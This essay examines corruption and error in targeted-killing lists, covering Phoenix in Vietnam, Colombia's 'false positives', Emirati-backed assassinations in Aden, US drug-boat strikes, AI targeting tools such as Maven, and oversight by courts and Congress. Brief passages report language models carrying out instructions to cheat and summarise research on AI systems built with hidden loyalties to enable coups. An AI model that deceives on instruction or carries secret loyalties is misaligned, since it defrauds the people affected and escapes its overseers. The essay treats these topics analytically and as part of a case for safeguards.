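During the Vietnam War, the United States and South Vietnam used the Phoenix programme to identify the Vietcong's clandestine agents so that their forces could capture or kill them. *The Theoretical Aspect of Targeted Killings* (Tovy, 2009) treats the programme as an early case of targeted killing. Militias, police and soldiers found the suspects on the ground, without drones.

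Phoenix kept a computer register of 73,697 people, with names, aliases and dates of birth. By the end of the war, 15,438 of them were dead. In *How Free Is Free Riding in Civil Wars*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) used the register to study how many of the victims were real agents.

Local militias supplied nearly 56 percent of the intelligence that identified suspects. Their members often knew the people they accused, which could make them good informants but also gave them personal reasons to lie. Kalyvas and Kocher quote several accounts from interviews by the historian Mark Moyar. An American adviser told him of an informant who had freed his family from three generations of debt by reporting its creditors as Vietcong. A South Vietnamese colonel said members of one paramilitary force accused women who had rejected them.

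Officials could also benefit from false accusations. A CIA adviser recalled wondering whether a man on the blacklist was a Vietcong agent or a political or business enemy of the province chief. In the second case, the local official who might expose the false accusation could be responsible for it.

As a check on intelligence, Phoenix managers from 1971 marked a suspect as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one source they considered irrefutable, identified the person as an agent. About 11 percent of the people on the full register met this standard. The records contain no explanation of how managers decided that sources were independent, so three people repeating the same rumour might have counted as three sources.

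The label did not protect people with less evidence against them. The figures below cover 58,968 people whose fate the register records from January 1971.

| | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,079 | 50,889 |
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.3% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

Unconfirmed suspects were more than four times as likely to die as confirmed ones. Phoenix had a current address for nearly 64 percent of confirmed suspects but for less than 1 percent of unconfirmed ones, so the difference was apparently not because the authorities had tried harder to find the unconfirmed suspects. Kalyvas and Kocher's explanation is that real agents had safe houses, warnings and escape training, while a farmer whom a neighbour had falsely accused might be at home when the soldiers came.

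To estimate how many victims were innocent, researchers divided everyone into innocent people and real Vietcong. They assumed that confirmation did not change a person's chance of being caught, and that the ratio of innocent people to Vietcong differed between the unconfirmed and confirmed groups by the same factor, about 26, as the ratio of people caught to people still free did. They then looked for every combination of numbers that fitted the register.

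Under these assumptions, the programme killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for each real agent, with a middle estimate of 78. For deaths alone, the lowest estimate was 4.7 innocent people per agent and the middle estimate was 10.3. Real Vietcong made up an estimated 40 to 55 percent of the names on the register, a much larger share than these ratios suggest. On this account, the main problem was that the authorities mostly caught the innocent people listed.

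The exact ratios are less convincing than the pattern in the table. Nobody had an independent record of who was guilty, and the assumed factor of 26 partly builds in the conclusion that people who escaped were agents. In the middle estimate, Phoenix killed or captured only 344 of the about 27,650 real agents on the register, which is surprisingly low even for a badly run programme.

Thomas Thayer, an official American analyst, had offered a different explanation, that Phoenix caught ordinary Vietcong members but not their leaders. Kalyvas and Kocher tested this by controlling for each suspect's alleged party membership and rank, and this changed the result little. But those details came from the same informants as the accusations.

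Another possibility is that suspects were confirmed only if they lived long enough. The register lacks the dates needed to rule this out. But if this were the main explanation, a larger share of captives than of dead suspects should have been confirmed, because interrogators kept adding to captives' files. Fewer than 1 percent of captives were confirmed, compared with about 3 percent of those killed.

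The estimates also do not show how much of the harm resulted from corruption. They do not separate men denounced by their debtors from men whom honest informants confused with someone else. *Fog of War* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2016), a shorter account of the research, argues that armies desperate for information will use almost any source, which lets malicious people settle local scores. The evidence supports this as one cause, but nobody has counted the malicious accusations.

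The abuse can be measured only because the programme's managers recorded both their doubts and what happened to the suspects, and the US National Archives kept the data. The confirmation rule might have saved many people if confirmation had been required before a raid instead of just noted in a file. Even then, a group of neighbours could have got around the rule by agreeing to tell the same lie.

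### Rewards for bodies in Colombia

The Colombian army counted dead guerrillas as a measure of success and rewarded soldiers for killing them. Some units, operating on the ground without drones, responded by murdering civilians and reporting them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives".

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal set up under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with its largest guerrilla group, has made the most authoritative count. JEP's order *Auto OPV 305* (2024) records that in February 2021 the tribunal provisionally identified 6,402 victims of killings and forced disappearances from 2002 to 2008. The public prosecutor's office had reported 2,248, according to MercoPress' *Investigation into Colombian forces extrajudicial killings of 6,402 civilians* (2021).

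*Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) reports a higher total, released in April 2026, that covers 1990 to 2016. The original count covered only 2002 to 2008, so the extra 1,435 deaths don't show that it was too low. The tribunal's president expects the new total to rise as more soldiers confess.

Many cases began without a named suspect. Recruiters offered young men from poor communities jobs that did not exist and took them to remote areas, where soldiers killed them, according to Colombia One's *JEP Invites Former Presidents Uribe and Santos to Testify on False Positives*. Families later found their missing relatives dressed as guerrillas. The murderers could invent an innocent man's membership of an armed group after he was dead, so they did not need to get him onto a kill list.

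Soldiers gained bonuses and extra holiday, and their commanders had better results to report. In its ruling on the La Popa battalion, the tribunal found that institutional incentives and operational pressure had encouraged the crimes, according to *Boletín 90*, a bulletin from the human rights lawyers' group Comisión Colombiana de Juristas. It also found that commanders had helped plan the murders, carry them out and cover them up. The battalion killed and forcibly disappeared 135 people between January 2002 and July 2005, according to the summary of the ruling in ABColombia's *Macro Caso Case 03* (2026).

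The army normally checked killings through combat reports passed up the chain of command. This check failed because the people who wrote and approved a report could benefit from the death it described. A senior officer who had demanded more guerrilla deaths had little reason to ask why someone reported as a guerrilla had recently come from a distant city to look for work.

In an outside review, the tribunal examined a representative sample of 796 combat deaths that 19 military units had reported on Colombia's Caribbean coast for 2002 to 2008. It found 604 of them unlawful, almost 76 percent, according to JEP (2025), so at most about 24 percent were the legitimate combat casualties the units had claimed. The unlawful share may be lower elsewhere, because the coast was one of the regions the tribunal had singled out for investigation. The tribunal charged 28 retired members of the army, including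 three generals and two brigadier generals.

The scandal became national news in 2008, after families in Soacha, a municipality next to Bogotá, traced missing young men to distant places where the army had reported them as combat deaths. The families knew when the men had left home and what they had been doing before they left. A reviewer could have found the contradictions by comparing those details with the army's reports.

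Rewards can also distort who ends up in prison, because people who sell a prisoner have an obvious reason to exaggerate his importance. Kalyvas and Kocher cite a report on 517 detainees at the US prison in Guantánamo Bay. Afghans and Pakistanis had handed over 86 percent of them after the United States offered large bounties. According to the report, 92 percent of the detainees were not al-Qaeda fighters, though not all of those were necessarily innocent, since some may have fought for the Taliban.

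No public evidence suggests that American drone crews were paid per kill. The Colombian case is still relevant to air strikes because it shows how easily an armed force can record any dead man as an enemy. A corrupt officer could hide a murder the same way under a rule like Operation Haymaker's, which counted unidentified dead as enemies by default.

### A terrorist label for political rivals in Aden

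The Emirati programme in Aden began with a list of named people. In 2015 the UAE was fighting in Yemen as part of a Saudi-led coalition and responsible for security in the south. It hired Spear Operations Group, an American company that employed former special forces soldiers. Isaac Gilmore, a former US Navy SEAL who became Spear's chief operating officer, told the BBC that the company's first target was Anssaf Ali Mayo, a member of parliament and the Aden leader of Islah, the Yemeni branch of the Muslim Brotherhood.

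In December 2015, one of the men was carrying a bomb towards the door of a building when another opened fire along the street and disrupted the plan, according to BuzzFeed News' *American Mercenaries Were Hired To Assassinate Politicians In The Middle East*. Mayo survived. A drone was overhead, but it only filmed the attack.

The UAE had a political interest in weakening Islah. The country bans the Muslim Brotherhood, and its rulers see the movement's political activism and support for elections as a threat. The United States has never classified Islah as a terrorist organisation. When the BBC pointed this out, Gilmore replied that "one person's civil leader and cleric, is another person's terrorist leader".

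By that reasoning, whoever writes the list can decide which politicians are terrorists. A contractor has little reason to question a name from a client, especially if the client is paying for the killing. No public account describes an independent review of the evidence against Mayo before the attack. The CIA denied approving the operation.

The UAE's recruitment in Yemen also suggests that politics affected who counted as an enemy. The BBC reported that the UAE recruited former al-Qaeda members into the Yemeni forces it supported, and that a whistleblower supplied 11 names. This is hard to explain as a simple campaign against terrorists when contractors were also hunting an elected politician, although governments can have sound reasons to recruit people who have left an armed group.

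The evidence for the attack on Mayo is strong. In 2018 BuzzFeed News, which had obtained the drone footage, revealed Spear's role. Spear's founder, Abraham Golan, admitted the programme: "I was running it. We did it" (Times of San Diego, 2026). He said the UAE had authorised it within the coalition. Mayo has since sued Golan, Gilmore and another former Spear employee in an American court, according to OPB's *Yemeni politician says former U.S. soldiers tried to kill him* (2026).

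The evidence about who ordered the later killings is less direct. Gilmore and a colleague said their own mission ended in 2016, but assassinations in the south became more frequent. A Yemeni officer who had worked with the Emiratis told the BBC that Spear's men switched to training Emirati officers, who then trained Yemenis to carry out the killings. Two men said they had carried out assassinations unrelated to terrorism after Emirati soldiers trained them.

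Reprieve's *In the news* says the victims of the programme included politicians, imams and members of civil society. The charity investigated 160 killings between 2015 and 2018 and found that only 23 of the victims, about 14 percent, had links to terrorism, according to the BBC. It said all the killers had used Spear's method, a distraction bomb followed by a shooting.

This does not prove that the UAE ordered the other 137 deaths. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State were also active in southern Yemen, and any trained group can combine a bomb with a gunman. Testimony from people who say they took part is better evidence of Emirati involvement than the method of attack, but it does not cover every case.

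The Emirati government called the BBC's allegations "false and without merit". It said it had supported counter-terrorism operations at the invitation of Yemen's government and its international allies, had not targeted people without links to terrorism, and had complied with international law. That answer does not explain why Mayo was a target. The UAE could help settle the matter by publishing its evidence against him and the rest of the list.

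### The strikes on alleged drug boats

Since 2 September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says were smuggling drugs. The first strike killed 11 people, whom President Trump described as members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. His administration had designated the gang a terrorist organisation earlier that year. By the end of 2025 the strikes had killed more than 100 people.

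The administration relies on the president's constitutional powers, but it also told Congress in autumn 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that their smugglers were "unlawful combatants". It argues that the cartels are organised and violent, that their drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and that this amounts to an attack on the country. If there is an armed conflict and the smugglers are fighters in it, the military does not have to try to arrest them first.

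Critics, including United Nations human rights officials and many specialists in the law of war, reject both steps. They argue that selling a dangerous drug is a serious crime but not an armed attack, and that a smuggler is a criminal suspect. A terrorist designation lets the government freeze assets and prosecute supporters, but does not by itself authorise killing. Outside armed conflict, killing must be a last resort, and the US Coast Guard has long intercepted suspected smuggling boats and arrested their crews rather than killing them.

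The critics have the stronger argument on whether an armed conflict exists. Alston's doubts about a worldwide war with al-Qaeda's loosely tied associates apply more strongly to drug gangs. The traffickers on the US military's Afghan list were a different case, because the military suspected them of financing the Taliban, which was fighting American troops. Drugs kill many people, but those deaths do not make the drug trade an armed conflict.

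The strikes also resemble signature strikes. After a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the people on a boat before attacking it. A boat might carry a gang member, a fisherman earning extra money and a passenger who did not know about the cargo. Even if the intelligence about the drugs is right, it does not establish each person's role.

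Whether any of this is corruption is still unclear. The administration announces many of the strikes and defends them as policy, unlike the UAE, which denies targeting political opponents. A bad legal argument can lead to deaths without anyone using the process for private or factional gain. Evidence that officials knew a boat carried no drugs, or chose it to help a political ally or hurt a personal enemy, would suggest corruption. The government has released videos of many strikes but very little of the intelligence behind them, so outsiders can't check how it chose the boats.

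## Does automation make corruption easier or harder?

Automation makes corruption easier for people who control a targeting program, because they need fewer people to cooperate. It can make corruption harder for people who only supply information, such as an informant with a grudge, because software can compare his reports with everyone else's. Little direct evidence supports either claim. The known cases of corruption did not involve tampering with targeting software, so both claims are based on experiments, older abuses and reasoning about what could happen.

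### Fewer people who can refuse

A manual targeting process needs many analysts, lawyers and operators, and any of them can object, refuse or leak. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese people in a village where they found mostly old men, women and children. War on the Rocks recounts how a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the killing from above, landed several times to help the villagers, and challenged the orders of an officer, William Calley. More people would probably have died if Thompson had not been there.

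If each person who knows that a killing is corrupt has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of 100 such people does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With five people, it is about 10 percent. This calculation overstates the protection a large staff provides, because most people in a big targeting cell see only a fragment of a case and would not know that anything was wrong. A corrupt commander can also choose colleagues who will keep quiet.

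Software has already reduced the number of people involved in some targeting work. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a wartime cell of over 2,000. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then oversaw Maven, said that by June 2026 it would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to SoylentNews. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has assured senators that "humans make decisions", Lyngaas reports, but that would be true even if only one human were involved.

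According to Katrina Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Maven's founder, Drew Cukor, wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver the software's findings straight to the people running operations. This saves time, and US Central Command says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. But bypassing the intelligence staff also removes a separate group who might have asked where a finding came from.

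*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but that a political or military leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to him alone. A developer could also build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a handful of trusted researchers doing this with a new system to which they have privileged access. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that security forces restrain a government even when they obey it, because it must avoid antagonising them or doing too much harm to the people they come from.

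These works are about the future, and mostly about systems far more capable than SKYNET or Lavender. Armed forces also may not shrink so far. Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, argues that wars for survival between technological equals escalate until only large numbers of people can settle them. This argument is less reassuring about counter-terrorism, because a small staff can run a campaign for years. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, saw little sign in September of a revolution in Pentagon office work.

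Corrupting a kill list requires much less control over the state than a coup does. Someone who wants a rival killed only has to get one name past a few approvers, without taking over the country's ministries, barracks and streets.

### Asking a machine instead of a person

Experiments suggest that people cheat more readily through a machine if they don't have to spell out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. The share fell to about 75 percent when they had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each roll, about half when they chose the examples that trained the machine, and about 15 percent when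 they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

An officer who wants to get an innocent man killed by nominating him as a target has to write down the man's name and a false accusation. With a scoring program, the officer might only have to choose the training examples or demand more targets, without telling anyone what he expects to happen.

The researchers also gave written instructions to people and language models. People carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 60 percent in a task about tax evasion and about 95 percent in the die task. Adding an explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most but usually did not eliminate it.

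The stakes were tiny, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and lying about a die roll is very different from killing someone. Newer models may refuse more often, but a classifier like SKYNET can't refuse because it only calculates scores.

Designers could build refusal into a weapon. *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* describes a common view that this would help weapons comply with the law, for example by calling off an attack when many civilians are nearby. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *I'm afraid I can't do that* points out that governments promise to keep weapons under human control, and a machine that can refuse orders weakens that control. Refusal is also a weak protection against corruption at the top, since whoever can change the software can switch it off, which was not possible with a person like Thompson.

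### One setting, thousands of names

Suppose a program has scored a million people and 2,000 of them are above the threshold. An official then lowers the threshold slightly, which adds 5,000 more. Adding them by hand would have required many people to write 5,000 nominations. Changing a definition can have the same effect. If "member of an armed group" comes to include anyone who works for its political wing, elected politicians and their clerks become targets without anyone accusing them individually.

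Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that officials could skew models to support predetermined outcomes. Such a change can look like routine technical work. The anti-corruption group's earlier paper, *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence*, uses the term "corrupt AI" for the abuse of AI by public power holders for private gain. *A report on corruption risks arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Russian university HSE, lists some of the human risks: officials can blame the system, investigators may struggle to find out who was responsible, and the system's users are psychologically distant from the victims.

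A broad change is a clumsy way to kill one rival, because it endangers thousands of other people and is likely to attract attention. It is more useful to someone who wants to persecute a whole group, such as an opposition party.

### What software can catch

The argument for automation begins with cases where involving many people in a large organisation did not prevent abuses, such as the Phoenix programme in Vietnam and the Colombian army's murders. Adding staff helps little if they all fear their commander or share in the rewards.

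Software can apply a rule to every case. In Phoenix, it could have withheld every name that the managers had not confirmed, no matter who asked for it. Transparency International accepts that automated decisions could make public services more consistent. However, software would also apply a bad rule to every case.

Software can also record every query and change. Köbis and colleagues note that people who delegate to machines may leave more evidence than people who delegate to other people. A commander's spoken hint to a subordinate may leave no trace, but a log would show who lowered the threshold and when. An investigator could then find all 5,000 names that the change added.

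Software is most useful against a malicious informant when it compares his reports. Suppose he has given 40 tips, and 12 of them accuse members of one family that makes up 5 percent of the district's population. If he had picked people at random, about two of the tips would have accused members of that family. An analyst who handled three of the tips might miss the pattern, but a search across all 40 would reveal it at once. The family may include many militants, so the pattern justifies an investigation but does not prove that the informant is lying.

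AI has had some success in protecting public procurement from corruption, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Its briefing *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić, 2025) lists the ability to combine different kinds of data among the main benefits, and poor data and opaque models among the problems. Procurement is easier to check than a kill list, because an auditor can compare an invoice with the goods that arrived.

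### One name and three reports

In a hypothetical case, a militia commander allied with a foreign army wants to get rid of his rival for district governor. He submits the rival's name as a militant, with reports from his intelligence officer, a police post and a village elder. All three reports repeat the claim of one informant, who owes the commander money.

Suppose that one in 50 men in the candidate's position works with the militants, which gives odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that an honest source is five times as likely to accuse a man if he is a militant as if he is not. The reports then change the odds as follows:

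- Three independent honest reports: 1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 49, or about 72 percent
- One honest report: 5 to 49, or about 9 percent
- A report from someone who would accuse the man either way: still 1 to 49, or 2 percent

The candidate's real chance of being a militant is 2 percent, but anyone who treats the reports as independent would put it at 72.

In a manual process, an analyst writes a profile saying that three sources agree, and perhaps 30 people handle the file. One of them may recognise the proposed target from an election poster or notice that the reports share an odd phrase. But if nobody is assigned to check whether the sources overlap, the target's life depends on whether that person happens to be at work and is willing to speak up.

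**With a scoring system**, the program counts three reports and gives the candidate a score of 72. The threshold is 70, so his name goes to an officer, who sees the score and approves the name. The commander can't intimidate the program, as he might a junior analyst, but its score depends on the reports he sent. The staff who might have recognised the candidate no longer see the file. A log could help an investigator uncover the fraud, but only after the candidate's death.

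With source tracing and two separate approvers, each report carries a code for the person it first came from. Three reports carry the same code, so the program counts them as one and gives a score of 9, and the name stays off the list. If the commander refuses to identify his sources, the program should count all his untraced reports as one.

Tracing would not help if three people really did agree to tell the same lie. The score would be 72 again, and the two approvers would have to catch the lie. One works for the military command and the other for an agency with different superiors and its own informants. The second approver has to find evidence that did not come from the commander and check the list of election candidates to see who would gain from the death.

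This arrangement might let a real militant escape. If three honest neighbours saw the militant carrying a rifle and told an elder who won't name them, the program would count their accounts as one.

### Who controls the settings and the records

The safeguards in the invented case work against a commander who can only send in reports, but they would fail against an official who could switch off source tracing, lower the threshold and choose both approvers. That official would need less help than a corrupt officer in the manual process, and each of his decisions could affect more people.

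An officer who wants more targets should therefore need the agreement of an official from another institution to change the threshold or the definition. Analysts should check a sample of the added names before anyone acts on them. In an emergency, a commander could make the change alone, but it would expire after three days unless the other official confirmed it.

The unit that uses the program should not hold the only copy of the logs, because its members could alter or delete them. Keeping a second copy elsewhere endangers informants, whom militants may kill if the records leak. Replacing informants' names with codes reduces that danger. A reviewer needs to know whether several reports came from the same informant, but usually does not need the informant's name.

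*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of simulated governments run by AI agents, also recommends auditable logs, along with human oversight and enforceable limits on procedure. The study is weak evidence about real institutions, because a language model judged which of the agents' actions were corrupt. Logs help only if someone reads them. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, an army could assign another 40 to check sources and changes and still need far fewer people than before.

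Those reviewers need protection from the people they review. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's testing office and moved to replace senior military lawyers. This does not prove corruption, but a corrupt minister could use the same powers to remove anyone who questioned a name on the list. Two approvers are not really separate if the same minister can dismiss them both. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that only another institution can remove a reviewer.

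Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and that developers audit it for hidden loyalties. These measures could expose a program built to serve one person, but they would not stop a president who can dismiss the approvers, the auditors and the official who keeps the logs.

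## Can legislatures, courts, suppliers and the press stop abuse?

Outside checks have exposed wrongful killings and changed some rules, but they have rarely prevented a killing. Congress mostly reviews strikes after they happen, and American judges have declined to rule on whether they were lawful. Suppliers often can't see how the military uses their products. Reporters have uncovered the most, often with help from people who risked prison.

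### What the intelligence committees see

The Senate and House intelligence committees see more information about CIA drone strikes than the rest of Congress. Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate committee, wrote in a May 2012 letter to the Los Angeles Times that the committee received key details shortly after every strike. She added that its staff had held 28 monthly meetings to review strike records and question officials about legality, accuracy and civilian deaths. A month later, the newspaper reported that staff from both committees went to CIA headquarters to watch videos of the strikes, and sometimes saw the intercepts behind them.

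No American court has examined drone strikes as closely as the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff. But the staff review strikes only afterward, and they rely on evidence from the CIA. A video may show whether children were in a courtyard, but it won't show that analysts linked a phone to the wrong man. Relying on the agency is also risky. The committee's own study of CIA interrogations, published in summary in 2014, concluded that the agency had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information.

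Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in February 2013 that CIA strikes had typically killed fewer than ten civilians a year. The figures came from the executive branch, and she said the committee had done its utmost to verify them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted more than 50 civilian deaths in Pakistan in 2011. The Bureau may have counted some militants as civilians, but the committee has never published its figures or explained how it checked them.

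Alston (2011) concluded in *The CIA and Targeted Killings Beyond Borders* that congressional oversight had given the CIA a "free pass" and that the agency's internal controls, including its inspector general, had "no discernible impact". He wrote eight months before Feinstein's letter, so he may have underestimated how much the committee's staff examined. But her letter does not answer his main point, because she names no strike that the committee prevented and no person whom it got removed from a list, though any such successes are secret.

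Congress can stop a programme by refusing to pay for it. In January 2014 it instead protected the CIA's role in drone strikes, with a provision in the secret part of a budget bill that hindered President Obama's plan to move the strikes to the military. Senator Dianne Feinstein had said in 2013 that the CIA was more patient and careful than the military. Congress can also vote to end a campaign, but in October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to halt the strikes on alleged drug boats.

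### The demands for answers about AI

After the strike on the school in Minab in February 2026, Democrats in Congress repeatedly asked whether software had contributed to mistakes. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports a September letter to defence officials that raised concerns that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations may have followed. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited Minab and the near-seizure of a Chinese ship as examples of AI misuse, and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November.

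These requests came from the minority party, which can ask questions but normally can't issue a subpoena without the majority's support. Even members of the relevant committees may know little. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees. She said there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to "know that for a fact". Mehr is an Iranian outlet and a weak source on this war. If the quotation is accurate, she knew less than the reporters who had heard about Maven's role from senior officials.

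The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives with no power over legislation, held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but no Pentagon official who could have said how often Maven is wrong. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

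A Senate panel also approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, but its approval does not make them law. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argued that the senators' steps left important gaps in protecting civilians. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian harm, in *Questions for Congress*. Even without seeing target files, a committee could learn a lot by asking for a program's latest error rate, the size of the sample behind it, and the name of the office that drew the sample.

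### Why American courts turn these cases away

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a federal court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen. The press had reported that Anwar was on a kill list. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, for two main reasons. First, people can sue only over an injury of their own, a rule called standing, and Bates held that the father could not sue on behalf of an adult son who could have come forward himself. Second, under the political question doctrine, courts leave some decisions, including many about war, to the president and Congress.

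Bates found the result unsettling and asked why the government needed a judge's approval to tap an American's phone abroad but not to kill him. A drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and another strike killed his 16-year-old son Abdulrahman two weeks later. The family sued again, this time for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that the courts could hear the case, but dismissed it because no law let relatives sue officials over such a killing and she would not create a new right to do so.

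*Jaber v. United States* concerned a strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir in August 2012. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, went to meet three strangers who wanted to see him. His relative Waleed, a policeman, went along to protect him, and the strike killed all five men. The family asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. In 2017 an appeals court in Washington rejected the case as a political question.

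Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate opinion criticizing the outcome. She believed that precedent left her no choice, but asked who would check this power if judges would not. She wrote that congressional oversight "is a joke — and a bad one at that". Her remark carries weight because she was a conservative judge ruling for the government, but she had no knowledge of what happened in the committees' secret meetings.

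Two journalists who believed they were on a kill list brought the third case, *Zaidan v. Trump*. Ahmad Zaidan relied on the leaked slide showing his high SKYNET score. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from Syria, said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016. In 2018 Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim because a high score did not show that anyone had listed him for killing, but she let part of Kareem's case continue. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. Collyer dismissed the rest in 2019 because it could not go ahead without that evidence. In 2021 an appeals court ended the case on the separate ground that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the strikes and had aimed them at him.

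These rulings leave a listed person with almost no way to sue. Before a strike, he can't prove that he is on the list because the list is secret. Afterwards, courts may dismiss his relatives' suit under the political question doctrine, and even if they don't, there may be no law that gives the relatives a remedy.

Lawsuits have worked better at forcing the government to publish documents. The ACLU obtained the 2013 White House rules this way. In 2014 an appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of a secret memo in which Justice Department lawyers had argued that killing Anwar al-Aulaqi would be lawful. These cases did not save anyone already on a list, but most of what the public knows about the official process comes from them.

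### What courts in Israel and Germany did

In 2006, the Israeli Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that the killing policy was not a matter for judges. It set conditions for each killing, including an independent investigation afterwards, and said that innocent people who were harmed should receive compensation in appropriate cases.

An investigation into an earlier strike shows what this approach can achieve. In 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, killing him and at least 13 civilians. After further proceedings in the Supreme Court, the government agreed to set up a commission. In 2011 the commission found that the civilian toll was disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence, and concluded that nobody had committed a crime. In the United States, no court has ordered or prompted a comparable inquiry for the family of an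 innocent victim. But the Israeli findings came almost nine years after the bombing, and the 2006 conditions did not prevent the loose checks that officers later described in Gaza.

The bin Ali Jaber family also sued in Germany. American drones over Yemen used a satellite relay at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany, and the family argued that Germany had to stop unlawful strikes that relied on the relay. In 2019 an appeals court in Münster partly agreed and told the German government to check whether the strikes complied with international law. A higher court overturned that decision in 2020.

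Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025 but did not rule out future ones. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state power and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The judges found no such danger here, partly because they considered the American reading of the law defensible. A future complainant with proof of systematic errors might succeed, but much of that proof would be in secret American files.

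### Should a special court review the list?

In 2013 Feinstein and another senator, Angus King, raised the idea of a special court for targeted killings, modeled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges meet in secret to approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. King was mainly concerned about the targeting of American citizens. An agency would take its file to a judge before adding a person to the list, and the judge would decide whether the evidence met the legal standard.

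Unlike every approver in the existing process, a judge does not work for the president and can't lose the job for refusing to approve a name. For a short list, review by a judge would add little delay. The military's proposals in Yemen and Somalia took an average of 79 days to approve, so a week of review would lengthen the process by less than a tenth.

One objection is that the judge would hear only the government. The surveillance court refused none of the 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance that it ruled on in 2012. Its presiding judge later replied that the figures didn't reflect much of the court's work, because in one three-month period the government had substantially changed about a quarter of its applications after the court reviewed them. Even so, a judge who reads only the agency's file is as vulnerable to being misled by a false phone link as the deputies are. The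 court would need a lawyer with security clearance to argue for the absent person, and that lawyer would need access to the raw intelligence.

James Robertson, a former judge on the surveillance court, objected that judges exist to settle disputes between parties and should not approve death warrants in secret. Jeh Johnson, formerly the Pentagon's top lawyer, doubted that a judge could usefully rule on whether a threat was imminent or capture was feasible, since both can change from hour to hour. These are good arguments against having judges approve individual strikes, but they are less convincing against a review of whether a man belongs to an armed group, which is mainly a question about past events.

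A third problem is scale. If a judge spent one day on each name, the 24 proposals in the American slides would take one judge about five weeks. A list of 37,000 names, like Lavender's, would take all 11 judges of the surveillance court 15 years, even if they did nothing else for 220 days a year. A court also can't review a signature strike in advance, because there is no name to put before it.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck proposed that Congress instead let relatives sue for damages after a strike. The judge would then have a real dispute, evidence about who died and a family to challenge the government's account. A lawsuit would come too late for the person killed, but the risk of one would give agencies a reason to check later targets more carefully. The law would also remove one of the obstacles that defeated the al-Aulaqi family. Congress has adopted neither proposal.

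### Google leaves Maven

Google was one of Maven's first suppliers. When its role became public in March 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. In June it told staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

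Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy secretary of defense, objected that the same software might save the lives of soldiers and civilians. His argument should be taken seriously, because a human analyst who misses a child in a video can also cause a death. But neither side had public evidence of how Maven affected the number of civilians killed.

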